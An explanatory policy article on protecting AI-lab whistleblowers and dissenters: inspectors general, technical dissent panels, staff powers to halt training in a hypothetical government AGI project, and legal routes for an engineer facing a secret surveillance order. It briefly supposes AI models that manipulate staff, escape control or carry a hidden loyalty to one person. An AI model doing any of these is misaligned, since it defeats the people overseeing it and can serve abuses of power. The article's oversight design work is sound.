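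Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within. They can see an agency's records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers, including staff of federal contractors. They need technical knowledge and secure jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Congress could create an inspector general for frontier developers, whether or not they have federal contracts, but would have to make that official harder to dismiss.

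Some agencies also have dissent channels for employees who object to a policy. The simplest kind only ensures that leaders hear the objection. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews technical disputes, and the employee can appeal. Ideally, the panel includes experts from outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this model for AI and would let a surrogate speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. A company could adopt the same procedure without a new law, but if its own leaders had made the disputed decision, it would need panel members they could not dismiss.

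### Staff in a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote about dissent channels while considering what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether a takeover would be wise. Her proposals show how much would still need to be built if staff came under state control.

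Under the scheme Hastings-Woodhouse describes, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a designated senior colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Those who ordered the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the time limit would contain the damage.

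The president could order a halt alone, but would need approval from a civilian board of technical experts to resume. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project, with a supermajority required for decisions that might be irreversible. She suggests appointing its members like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three of the five from one party.

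Contractors would need better protection too, because a disputed AI risk may not count as a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

These safeguards mostly protect against an unsafe model. The board would judge technical safety and, as far as possible, let policy officials decide what the government does with its AI. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power to other work, though she does want a plan ready for an "internal power grab". An engineer could stop training if they thought the model might escape, but would have no comparable power if they thought it worked perfectly and the president would use it against his opponents.

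### A secret order that breaks no law

Suppose the government sends a frontier developer a classified order to adapt its model to build profiles of American protesters from location data and social media posts. Government lawyers say, correctly, that agencies may buy this data and use it this way. The company's leaders agree. An engineer with a clearance is alarmed and wants to tell someone.

Something close to this may have happened at Yahoo. Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built software the year before to scan all its users' incoming email for US intelligence. Its chief executive had decided to comply, and the security team, on finding the program, first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo's security chief, Alex Stamos, resigned and told his staff he had been left out of the decision. Yahoo called the report misleading and said no such scanning existed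 on its systems. If Reuters was right, the public learned of the program more than a year after Stamos resigned over it.

The engineer in the example has few lawful choices, and most are inside the federal government.

- **An inspector general.** If the order came from the Defense Department, she could go to its inspector general. The law protects contractors' employees who report an "abuse of authority", which need not be illegal. But the abuse must be arbitrary and at odds with the agency's mission or the contract, which is hard to show when the head of the agency wants the work done.
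- **The intelligence committees of Congress.** If an intelligence agency gave the order, she would normally have to start with its inspector general and report an "urgent concern". The law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and officials could easily put her objection in that category.
- **A court.** Some surveillance laws let a company challenge an order before a secret court, as Yahoo did without success in 2008. They don't give that right to an employee whose company has agreed to comply.

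Her position is stronger if the government has hidden the programme from Congress. The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, so concealment could make an otherwise lawful programme a reportable breach. Even then, her report might not reach Congress promptly. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees got it only after the inspector general told them it existed.

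She could not lawfully give the classified details to METR, a journalist or the EU's AI Office. An engineer without a clearance is sometimes freer to speak. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who had no clearance, worked out that equipment in a locked room in San Francisco was copying internet traffic for the National Security Agency, though only cleared staff could enter the room. After he retired he gave documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, which used them in a lawsuit against AT&T in 2006. Prosecutors never charged him. Congress gave the phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008 and a judge dismissed the case, but by then the public knew about the room. If everyone who worked on frontier models needed a clearance, fewer people would be free to do what Klein did.

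Congress could give the engineer a better route by letting cleared staff at frontier developers report certain lawful orders directly to its intelligence and armed services committees. These could include orders to use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale, or to give a model a hidden loyalty to one person. A confidential report would not stop the order, but it would let other elected officials decide whether to hold a hearing, cut the funding or change the law. This responds to the main objection, which is that elected leaders set policy and engineers should not be able to reopen every decision they dislike. It also leaves more power with voters' representatives than a secret agreement between the president and a chief executive does. The route would fail if the committees already knew about the order and approved of it, and then the engineer could only resign or ask for other work.

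### Harm in another country

All these routes lead to American officials, although an American company's models can hurt people anywhere. In the Medicare case, Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about an incident involving an Australian government system. An OpenAI engineer who warned Australia sooner would have taken a major risk. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers reports to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign ones. If the information were classified, telling a foreign government could be a serious crime.

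State control would make teams of mixed nationality harder to keep together if each government bound its own citizens to its security agencies. China's 2017 intelligence law already requires Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models regardless of their conduct. A British engineer at Google DeepMind in London might learn that the parent company had accepted a secret American order that the British government would oppose. She would have no obvious way to tell British officials without breaking American secrecy rules.

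If staff answer only to the company, they avoid divided national loyalties, but foreigners have no protection beyond the company's goodwill. Making staff answer to the law protects foreigners only if governments share what they learn. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed to notify any country that a nuclear accident might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar treaty for AI, an engineer would report stolen weights or a model that had escaped control to her own regulator, which would have to warn the other countries, so she would not need to decide which foreign governments to tell.

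That could work for accidents, which no government wants, but not for deliberate harm, because a state that lawfully uses AI to attack or spy on another will not let its engineers warn the target. Governments could agree to limit such uses, but each would want proof that the others were complying. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing ways to check compliance in a separate project outside the secret AI programme, with lighter clearance rules so that foreign researchers could take part. Inspectors could then use these methods to discover violations without asking engineers to betray their countries.
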